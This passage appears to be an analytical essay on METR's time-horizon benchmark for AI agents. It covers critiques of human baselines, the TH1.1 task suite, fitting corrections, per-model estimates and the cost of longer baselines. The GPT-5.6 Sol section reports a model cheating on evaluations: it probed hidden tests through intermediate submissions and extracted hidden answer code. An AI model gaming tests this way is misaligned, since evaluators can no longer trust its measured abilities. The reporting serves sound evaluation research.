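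Witkin also cited the comparison on METR's own software, where staff were 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. He took it as near-certain proof that the baselines were inflated, possibly by a large factor. If a task takes a baseliner five hours and a specialist one hour, he argued, calling it a five-hour task misrepresents how much engineering work an AI can replace. This is a fair warning against reading the horizon as a measure of experienced employees' work. But the ratio comes from four problems that required knowledge of a particular program, and METR had designed most of its suite not to require such knowledge. Kwa and colleagues also thought their baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would shorten the recorded times.

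All of these points concern the level of the horizon. METR acknowledged in a January 2026 note that different reasonable conventions could change that level by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, top engineers would be faster than its baseliners, and using an ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean would increase task lengths by about 25%. METR considered it most important to apply one convention consistently.

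Witkin had heard this answer before and disagreed that the errors affect only the level of the time horizons. He expected specialists to save far more time on long tasks than on short ones, because short tasks leave little time to save. Correcting the sample would then narrow the range of task lengths, so the same AI progress would span fewer doublings and the doubling time would be longer.

METR's limited evidence suggests the opposite. Familiarity with the code saved the most time on the shortest problems, both in METR's own software and, judging by the annotators' estimates, on SWE-bench Verified. Using insiders' times would therefore widen the range of task durations and make growth look faster. But knowing a program is different from being a specialist in, say, graphics processors, and METR had not compared specialists with generalists on long tasks. Witkin is right that the errors need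 not be uniform, but it was unclear whether they made growth look faster or slower.

His separate argument about growth did not depend on how accurately METR had measured the human times. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have memorised during training, so these tasks could raise some models' results more than others.

Witkin also pointed out, correctly, that METR's confidence intervals treat the task lengths as fixed. He added that nobody could calculate proper intervals for the baselines, because the sample is biased and the same people attempted several tasks. Statisticians can account for people attempting several tasks by including each person's general speed in the model, but correcting the sample's bias requires data on people outside it.

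METR had not commented by the time the article appeared. A reader on Transformer suggested that Witkin make a testable prediction about how baseliners would perform if they were paid differently, and cited the July 2025 study as support for METR. Witkin replied that many of that study's human times were annotators' guesses and that AI companies were training their models for all of the benchmarks, so the benchmarks shared too many sources of error to confirm one another. He considered the graph decent evidence that AI was improving at software engineering, which he said everyone already knew, but thought it gave no usable information about how fast.

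That conclusion is too strong for the six-year trend. An error could hide the trend's approximate speed only if it changed by a large factor between short and long tasks, and Witkin did not show a change that large. His doubts matter more for recent models, whose results depend on the long tasks with the fewest successful baselines.

### Goel's count of the tasks that mattered in 2025

Shashwat Goel made a related criticism in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). He noted that the leading models' horizons had been between one and four hours all year, but METR's data contained only 14 tasks of that length, six of which took between two and four hours. He praised METR for publishing this information, but thought that investors and AI safety researchers were drawing far too strong conclusions from so few tasks.

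Goel's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR published its paper. It succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, but METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspected that Anthropic had deliberately avoided training the model in that field, which would mean the horizon partly reflected that choice.

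Six tasks can establish little about a model's ability. A model that can complete a quarter of all such tasks has an 18% chance of failing all six if they are independent (0.75 to the sixth power), and a higher chance if most of them require the same skill. HCAST's task descriptions are also public, so a company could train a model on similar problems, deliberately or not. One or two extra successes would noticeably raise the model's time horizon.

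The recorded durations turn these small differences in score into large differences in time horizon. A commenter on Goel's post compared three models on METR's suite. OpenAI's o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. An error in the recorded durations of the few tasks that separate the newest models therefore directly affects the apparent growth in time horizons.

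Goel also suspected that the exponential trend was almost built into the method. He could reproduce it from each model's overall score and the distribution of task lengths, without knowing which tasks the model had solved. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, replaced the S-shaped curve with a different one and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed the pattern to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores rising by a roughly constant amount each year. When another reader estimated each horizon only from tasks of similar length, the intervals became wider, but the overall trend was much the same.

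These replies answer the objection about the curve, since the horizons would have stopped growing if the models had stopped improving. However, they add no tasks that take between one and four hours.

METR largely agreed with Goel on that point. One of the paper's authors replied that the small number of tasks was near the top of his list of reasons people overrate the time horizon, and published the list as the January 2026 note. The note gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The author wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

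He still defended the long-run doubling time of six to seven months, which the paper had been designed to estimate. Goel's count barely weakens that figure, because the six-year trend also uses tasks that take seconds or minutes. It does weaken claims about individual models and about whether growth sped up during 2025, which depend on the longer tasks. METR acknowledged that its lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem and planned to add most of the remaining HCAST tasks and some new ones.

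## January to June 2026: more long tasks, few of them timed, and models that solved most of them

METR released its enlarged suite, TH1.1, in January 2026. The suite has 31 long tasks, which take a skilled person eight hours or more, compared with 14 in the 2025 suite. Only five of the 31 have timed durations, one fewer than before.

### The enlarged suite

| | 2025 suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
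| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Long tasks | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with timed durations | 6 | 5 |
| Long tasks without timed durations | 8 | 26 |

METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. The added tasks all came from HCAST and had been left out of the 2025 suite, but had since passed METR's quality checks. METR also revised 53 existing tasks, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. Most of the tasks it removed or revised had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent pass without solving the problem.

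The 26 new human times can change a model's horizon even when its results stay the same. The invented agent from the first section had a horizon of 86 minutes. If METR changed the length of the four-hour task to eight hours, the same successes and failures would give a horizon of about 105 minutes.

Estimates supply 84% of the long tasks' durations, whereas Nguyen and Fithian report that only 29% of tasks in the whole suite lack a valid measurement.

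### New horizons for old models

METR recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the 2025 suite. It skipped models that were no longer available, needed major changes to the software connecting them to tools, or were far behind the leading models when they came out. The table gives seven of the results, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A few of the figures for the 2025 suite differ from those in the original paper.

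| Model | 2025 suite | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
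| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR had also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running the agents, with Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the effect of this change, METR ran some models on both systems. On the old tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes with the switch to Inspect, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, o3's horizons on the two systems were 116 and 119 minutes, and two other models also had nearly equal results. METR attributed most of the changes in the table to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

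The additional long tasks made the estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon more precise. The upper end of its confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval still does not account for errors in the task lengths.

### Doubling times by starting year

The new suite also changed the doubling time. METR calculated it for three periods, each starting from a different model release date. The last column shows how long five doublings would take at the TH1.1 rate. Five doublings would raise Claude Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to about one working month of 167 hours.

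| Models released since | Doubling time, 2025 suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Five doublings at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 2.7 years |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 1.8 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 1.2 years |

METR gave confidence intervals for only three of the six doubling times. It gave none for the 89-day doubling time since 2024, which is the fastest of the six and is based on the shortest period.

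Over the same period, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the new suite than on the 2025 suite, falling from 165 to 131 days since 2023 and from 109 to 89 days since 2024. The choice of period has a larger effect, because starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time on the 2025 suite by 44%, from 196 to 109 days. Most of the difference between the 197-day and 89-day figures therefore comes from faster growth in recent years, which was already measurable on the 2025 suite.

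The near-identical results since 2019 provide little evidence about the effect of the new tasks. METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1, so both trend lines use the same old estimates for those three models. These early points strongly influence the slope.

For the period since 2023, the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days falls just inside the old suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. That interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, so the two results should have been closer. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, and it accepted a small change in the trend in exchange for a better suite.

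The faster growth came partly from lower horizons for models too weak to complete long tasks. From GPT-4 (November 2023 version) to GPT-5, horizons doubled 4.0 times on the old suite and 5.9 times on TH1.1. About two-thirds of the difference comes from GPT-4's horizon, which fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and the other third comes from GPT-5's, which rose. Errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks would mainly affect GPT-5's share.

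TH1.1 also leaves open whether the doubling time is constant. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis on LessWrong, fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 results. One had a constant doubling time, two had growth that sped up, and one levelled off. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that some of these curves would fit the models since 2019 poorly. The post's author then added the older models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none captured a visible bend in the trend.

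### Why five very long tasks are too few

In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could complete almost all of it. By spring 2026, the leading models' time horizons were far above the one-to-four-hour range, in which Goel had counted 14 tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026).

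Suppose a model solves three of those five tasks. Its observed success rate is 60%, but its success rate on all tasks of this kind could be very different. A standard formula for proportions, the Wilson interval, treats a true rate *p* as plausible if

|0.6 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/5)

The square root gives the typical distance between the true rate and the share solved in a random sample of five tasks. When samples are large, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 times that distance of the true rate, and the formula uses this as an approximation for small samples. Solving for *p* gives a range from 23% to 88%. The model's 50% horizon would be well below the length of these tasks if the true rate were 23%, and well above it if the rate were 88%.

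The curve from the first section converts these success rates into horizons:

*h* = *t* × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/*b*)

The table applies this to tasks that all take 20 hours, with *b* set to 0.85, about the average slope on METR's 2025 suite.

| Tasks solved | Plausible true success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 23% to 88% | 5 to 210 hours |
| 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% | 12 to 90 hours |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% | 20 to 52 hours |

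More runs on the same five tasks would show more precisely how often the model completes them, but would not help much, because the main uncertainty is whether those tasks are typical of others of the same length.

METR's actual estimates also use the model's results on shorter tasks, but a strong model succeeds at nearly all of those. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes therefore adds almost no information about where it begins to fail. In a reply, a METR employee agreed that Opus 4.6's true 50% horizon was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately.

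The employee still defended comparisons between models. Every model attempts the same tasks, so METR can often tell which of two models is better without knowing either horizon precisely.

According to the post, the shortage was easy to fix because METR could afford to add longer tasks. METR's staff disagreed, partly because of the cost of timing people, and gave the example of MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks that METR had built with Epoch AI. AI models had solved part of MirrorCode before it was finished, and its tasks turned out to be less representative of those in METR's existing suite.

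### Claude Opus 4.6 and the March correction

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. The model's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. In February, a METR employee wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software engineering, made on 14 January, already felt much too conservative. Lee thought the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact, because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

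Joel Becker of METR, who remembered the estimate as 14 and a half hours, told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours.

METR now gives 11 hours 59 minutes, because on 3 March it corrected a mistake in the curve fit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that when the software fitted the horizon *h* and the slope *b*, it also subtracted a penalty proportional to *b*², which favoured flatter curves.

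A flatter curve lengthens the 50% horizon of a model that completes most of the suite. If a model succeeds on 90% of two-hour tasks, its horizon is 12.5 hours with a slope of 1.2 and 18 hours with a slope of 1. A flatter curve shortens the horizon of a weak model. If the model succeeds on only 10% of two-hour tasks, the same change in slope reduces its horizon from 19 to 13 minutes. By flattening the curves, the penalty had therefore widened the gap between the horizons of old and new models. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

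The corrected curve is still inaccurate for very short tasks. It predicts near-certain success on them, but even strong models sometimes fail, and the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate these failures. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now better and short tasks provide almost no evidence of how a model handles a day's work.

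METR also recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public. The 50% horizon barely changed for most models, but Opus 4.6's fell by almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from the five machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR thought the gains were probably real, since Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation problems of this kind.

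### Errors in the lengths of the longest tasks

Neither the bootstrap nor the March correction accounts for errors in the task lengths. METR estimated the size of these errors from tasks that had several successful baselines and from tasks that had both an estimate and a timed duration. It found that 80% of individual baselines were within about a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. An estimate of 20 hours could therefore belong to a task that takes 5 hours or 80.

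Even if estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, the longest recorded task lengths will tend to be overestimates. Both a 10-hour task and a 40-hour task can be mistakenly recorded as taking 20 hours, but there are more 10-hour tasks, so more of the tasks recorded at 20 hours will be overestimated than underestimated. This would make the horizons of the strongest models too long. The eight-hour limit on baselines has the opposite effect, but only on timed durations, which few long tasks in TH1.1 have.

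As a simple check, METR reduced every task length above eight hours to exactly eight. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, and some remained above eight hours. METR concluded that gross overestimates of long tasks' lengths were not driving the results. But when no task is longer than eight hours, a horizon above eight hours must come from extending the curve beyond the data, so the check also shows how much the curve's shape affects the horizon estimates.

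METR's other method, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds random errors to the task lengths and measures how the horizons change. It then extrapolates backwards to estimate what the horizons would be if the task lengths had no errors. For Opus 4.6, this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes. The adjustment is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data probably already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

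| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Before the March correction, as Becker remembered it | 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

All of these values are within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But the alternatives mostly lower the estimate. The interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it, whereas METR's checks suggest that the true horizon is more likely below 12 hours than above.

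### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour warning

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and published the result on 8 May. It estimated the 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day, it added the 16-hour warning to its results page. The Decoder reports that METR does not give precise estimates above 16 hours because so few tasks are that long.

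The upper limit of Mythos Preview's interval is 55 hours, lower than the 66 hours for Opus 4.6, although METR gave Mythos Preview the longer horizon. Since TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, both upper limits depend on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the suite's tasks. The lower limits are better supported because many more tasks take less than eight hours.

METR thought the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. A model that solved nearly every long task would stand out, but the results would not show whether its horizon was 50 hours or 500, so they would be of little use for calculating a doubling time.

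### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

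METR normally counts such runs as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the results with these runs left out and with them counted as successes.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first method can underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of the tasks legitimately if it had not found a shortcut. Counting the runs as successes credits it with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have shown most about the model's limits. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

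*GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (Transformer, 2026) points out that, by METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, so GPT-5.6 Sol is a poor data point for testing that trend.

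The rate of cheating also depends on METR's choices, such as the wording of the instructions. In a suite with many long tasks, a few disputed runs would matter less.

### Marcus's case for the 80% horizon

After METR published the Mythos Preview result, some commentators said the model had "broken" the graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that this was true only at the arbitrary level of 50% success. At 80%, he wrote, the existing tasks still left plenty of headroom, and at 95% even more. He considered 50% a low bar because he saw unreliability as the main problem with generative AI.

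Marcus is right that the 80% horizon is far below the length of the suite's longest tasks. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. TH1.1 has many tasks on both sides of that length, and more of them have timed durations.

However, METR reads the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and the curve has only two adjustable numbers. A model can therefore improve on hard tasks and receive a lower 80% horizon, as METR acknowledged in its January 2026 note. In the five-task example, the agent failed all eight runs of the 16-hour task. If it had succeeded in two of them and its other results had stayed the same, its 50% horizon would have risen from 86 to about 130 minutes, but its 80% horizon would have fallen from 32 to about 28 minutes.

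The choice of curve also affects 80% horizons more than 50% horizons. METR found that reasonable alternatives reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% but increased their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When it counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

Another problem is that "80% success" has two reasonable meanings. Suppose an agent succeeds on three one-hour tasks 98%, 80% and 20% of the time. Its success rate is 80% on the task of middling difficulty, but its average over the three is 66%. One-hour tasks therefore meet the 80% standard if it applies to the middling task, but not if it applies to the average. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* calls these the typical and marginal definitions and recommends the marginal one for predicting success on a randomly chosen task.

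In that reanalysis, the two definitions gave 80% horizons that differed by about a factor of ten. Kwa compared METR's 42-minute figure for the newest model, which he believed was Claude Opus 4.5, with the reanalysis's typical horizon of about 110 minutes and marginal horizon of 5 minutes. He argued that METR's method was closer to the marginal definition, but could not fully explain why the reanalysis gave such a low result.

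Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, suggested that the missing baselines were part of the reason. The reanalysis treated estimated durations as exact. If a task estimated at one hour actually takes four, models will fail it more often than expected, and one-hour tasks will appear to vary greatly in difficulty. That apparent variation lowers the marginal 80% horizon. Barry's model used only tasks with human baselines for this calculation and gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The result depends on how analysts handle the estimated durations, even at lengths well within the suite.

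Horizons at higher success rates would leave more headroom but would be even harder to measure. The curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 95% horizon of about 5 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, both in the range where the model's occasional failures on easy tasks distort the fit. METR thought that measuring 99% horizons would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than TH1.1 has in total. Almost all the tasks would also have to be free of errors. If faults made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

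## Spring 2026: the cost of timing people on tasks that take days

METR was already working on more long tasks when it released TH1.1 (METR, 2026). By spring, the best models could reliably complete all but about a dozen tasks in the suite, according to Lawrence Chan, then a METR researcher. Chan estimated in a LessWrong post that collecting two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of building the tasks.

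Chan, who posts as LawrenceC, wrote that the opinions were his own and not METR's. He recalled that many academics in 2024 were shocked that GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, cost a hundred thousand dollars. The human baselines for METR's 2025 suite of 170 tasks took 2,529 hours in total, so 50 tasks of this length would take more human time than all of those baselines combined.

### How the bill adds up

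The cost of timing people is roughly

cost = *N* × *k* × *T* × *w* / *p*

*N* is the number of tasks, *k* the number of successful baselines wanted for each, and *T* the hours an attempt takes. The variable *w* is the full cost of an hour, including wages, bonuses, recruitment and the review of recordings. Dividing by *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, accounts for the cost of failed attempts.

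Chan's figure of 3,200 hours is 50 × 2 × 32, which assumes that every attempt succeeds. A million dollars for 3,200 hours is $312.50 an hour, about three times the $100 an hour METR advertised in the winter of 2024–25.

Bonuses explain part of the difference. At the advertised rates, two people who each complete a task in 32 hours would earn $6,400 in wages and $3,200 in success bonuses between them, and the faster one would earn another $3,200. That comes to $200 an hour. If two others each work for 32 hours and fail, their wages add $6,400 and raise the cost to $300 per hour of successful work, close to Chan's implied rate. He did not give an hourly rate, so his million dollars could pay for expensive specialists who always succeed or for people at METR's old rates who fail half the time.

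The table shows both versions for 50 tasks with two successful baselines each. It also shows the cost for tasks that take one working month (167 hours).

| Task length | Attempts that succeed | Hours of work | Cost at $312.50 an hour | Cost at METR's 2024–25 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hours | All | 3,200 | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| 32 hours | Half | 6,400 | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
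| 167 hours | All | 16,700 | $5.2 million | $3.3 million |
| 167 hours | Half | 33,400 | $10.4 million | $5.0 million |

The figures in the last column are probably too low for tasks this long. METR set those rates for attempts of at most eight hours. Longer tasks need more expensive specialists, who still fail more often, so *w* rises and *p* falls as *T* grows. The true cost should therefore grow faster than task length.

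The formula also assumes that a failed attempt lasts as long as a successful one. If people who fail give up halfway through, on average, a 50% success rate raises the cost by half instead of doubling it.

Using one success rate for every task, by contrast, understates the cost. Suppose people succeed 80% of the time on half of the tasks and 20% of the time on the rest. The average is still 50%, but two successes take an average of 2.5 attempts on an easy task and ten on a hard one. The 50 tasks then need about 310 attempts instead of 200, which raises the cost from $2.0 million to $3.1 million. METR could save money by giving up on the hard tasks, but removing tasks because people fail them could leave a suite that is easier than the work it is supposed to represent.

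METR also pays for more hours than it records. It records a task's length as a geometric mean, but its costs depend on the ordinary mean, which is about 25% higher in its data. Fifty tasks with a recorded length of 32 hours each would therefore require about 4,000 hours of successful work, or $1.25 million at Chan's implied rate.

### What repeat baselines buy

Two baselines per task is few, given how much people differ in speed. ErnestScribbler puts the typical factor between people at 2.3, so about two thirds of them take between 1/2.3 and 2.3 times a task's typical time. METR's finding that 80% of baselines are within a factor of three of the true length implies nearly the same spread.

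The uncertainty in the geometric mean of *k* times is a factor of 2.3^(1/√*k*), which is 1.8 for two baselines and 1.45 for five. The table shows the resulting ranges for a task with a recorded length of 32 hours. The true length has about a two-in-three chance of being in the range shown. The costs are for 50 such tasks at $312.50 an hour, if no attempt fails.

| Successful baselines per task | Uncertainty factor | Likely range of the true length | Cost for 50 tasks |
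|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 14 to 74 hours | $0.5 million |
| 2 | 1.8 | 18 to 58 hours | $1.0 million |
| 5 | 1.45 | 22 to 46 hours | $2.5 million |
| 10 | 1.3 | 25 to 42 hours | $5.0 million |

Going from two baselines per task to five costs another $1.5 million and still leaves each task's length uncertain by almost half. But a time horizon depends on many tasks, and independent errors partly cancel. With two baselines on each of 50 tasks, differences between people make the typical task length across the suite uncertain by only about 9%. With five, the uncertainty falls to about 5%.

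METR could also use the same 100 baselines to time 100 tasks once each. The uncertainty across the suite would still be about 9%, but having twice as many tasks would help more, because METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. However, METR would have to build twice as many tasks, and it couldn't compare two times for the same task to spot a baseliner who was unusually slow or had the wrong expertise.

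A single baseline is little more precise than a careful guess. The spread in METR's estimates corresponds to a typical error of about a factor of three. Paying someone $10,000 to spend 32 hours on a task reduces that error to a factor of 2.3. The better reason to time people is that estimators may all misjudge long tasks in the same direction, an error that averaging over more tasks would not remove. Timing also has errors of this kind, such as those caused by missing times from slow workers.

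### People who can give a month

A contractor can do a 32-hour task in four full days or spread it over a few weeks of evenings. A one-month task would take 17 weeks for someone with ten free hours a week, and someone with a full-time job would have to take leave.

METR's 140 HCAST baseliners made about four attempts each. Getting two successful baselines for each of 50 one-month tasks would take 200 attempts at a 50% success rate. The same 140 people would each have to work full-time for about six weeks on average, and only some of them would have the right expertise for any given task. Nobody could attempt the same task twice, because the second attempt would measure memory as well as skill.

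Higher pay would attract more people, who could work in parallel. Ten specialists working 40 hours a week would need about 19 months to complete those 33,400 hours, and fifty would need about four. The difficulty is finding fifty people with rare skills who are all free in the same four months.

Long tasks also give people more time to drop out, whether from boredom, illness or a better offer. If each baseliner had a 5% chance of quitting on any working day, a rate chosen only for illustration, about 23% would quit within five working days and 40% within ten.

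| Task length | Chance of finishing | Paid days for each finished attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 working days | 81% | 4.6 |
| 21 working days | 34% | 39 |

At this rate, dropout adds 14% to the cost of a four-day task and 84% to the cost of a one-month task, even if everyone could solve both. It also biases the times, because someone who needs ten days for a task has a 60% chance of finishing, while someone who needs forty has a 13% chance. Even with no time limit, the successful times come mostly from fast workers, as they did under METR's eight-hour limit. A large payment on completion would keep more people going, but those least sure of finishing might then refuse to start.

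### Working without AI

By 2026, METR's ban on language models was a lot to ask of a software engineer. METR had run into the problem in a separate randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, which required them to do some of their work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and others withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to make those tasks faster. METR concluded that this had made the trial's results unreliable.

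An AI ban does not delay baseliners' own work, because the tasks are METR's. They still have to go without their usual AI tools for the whole attempt, which might last a month on a one-month task. The specialists who accept may be those who rely on AI least, so their unaided speed may not be typical of the field.

METR would also have to enforce the rule by reviewing screen recordings, and a one-month attempt produces 167 hours of them. If a reviewer finds that the baseliner asked a chatbot for help in the final week, METR loses an attempt that cost about $52,000 at Chan's implied rate.

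Allowing baseliners to use AI would make recruitment easier, but task lengths would then depend on which models they had. A task timed with the tools of 2026 would get a shorter length than an equally hard one timed in 2024, so measured time horizons would miss part of the progress in AI. Many developers also run several AI agents on different tasks at once, as METR noted about its trial, which makes it harder to tell how many hours to count for each task.

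### Building the tasks

Chan's million dollars does not cover writing the tasks or checking that they work. METR's 2024 rate for task writers was three times the cost of paying a person to do the task. At that rate, and assuming $100 an hour for the person doing the task, writing a 32-hour task would cost $9,600 and writing 50 of them would cost $480,000. Writing 50 one-month tasks would cost $2.5 million. These figures exclude the cost of METR's own staff, who would have to review everything.

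David Rein of METR said in his interview with Filan that METR can write tasks from scratch or find work that people have already done and adapt it to run in its test environment. Existing work is more likely to resemble what people do in their jobs, and some of it may come with a record of how long it took. But METR would still need a program to score the result, and a project that took a month usually has many acceptable results.

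Faults in tasks cost more to fix as the tasks get longer. METR later gave 13 of the 170 tasks in the 2025 suite both a new definition and a new human time. At the same rate, about four of 50 new tasks would need both. Replacing two baselines for each of those four would cost about $80,000 in total for 32-hour tasks and $420,000 for one-month tasks. METR can find some faults before timing starts by having a tester complete each task, but that takes about as long as a baseline.

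### Whether the suite would last

All of this takes time, and Chan thought that AI models might saturate a new set of tasks before it was complete, as had already happened to part of MirrorCode.

METR also had less time than it had planned for. In September 2025, Rein told Filan that a four-month doubling time would bring time horizons to 8 hours in spring 2026 and 16 hours that autumn. But in May 2026, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. At the same doubling time, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to one month in about 13 and a half months. The ten specialists in the earlier example would need 19 months to time 50 one-month tasks, so they would finish about half a year after models reached that horizon.

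If METR keeps the number of tasks fixed and makes them longer as horizons grow, the cost grows at the same rate as the horizons. With a four-month doubling time, it rises eightfold each year. The table starts from Chan's figure of a million dollars for 50 tasks of 32 hours, and doesn't include any increase in hourly cost or in failures.

| Doubling time | Yearly growth | Bill after one year | Bill after two years |
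|---|---|---|---|
| 197 days (TH1.1, since 2019) | 3.6 times | $3.6 million | $13 million |
| 131 days (TH1.1, since 2023) | 6.9 times | $6.9 million | $48 million |
| Four months | 8 times | $8 million | $64 million |
| 89 days (TH1.1, since 2024) | 17 times | $17 million | $290 million |

With a four-month doubling time, the tasks would take 256 hours after one year and about 2,050 hours, or a working year, after two. The range in the last column is very wide because nobody knows which doubling time will hold, and METR would need the new tasks to measure it.

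METR pays for a baseline only once and can reuse it for every later model. Rein said in 2025 that running an agent on a long task cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would charge. If METR scored 20 models on a million-dollar set of baselines, the baselines would cost $50,000 per model. But the set stays useful only while its tasks are near the length that the best models complete about half the time. Tasks between 16 and 128 hours long cover three doublings of the time horizon, or one year at the four-month rate.

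Chan expected the problem to get worse. If progress continued at its current rate, he thought it likely that by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could show that a leading model lacked dangerous capabilities. But Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* suggested that very long software projects might still be beyond the models. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, one speaker called the present a golden age of benchmarking, because benchmarks can reveal more when models are more capable. That supports building longer tasks, but timing people on them would still be slow.

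### Small sums for an AI developer

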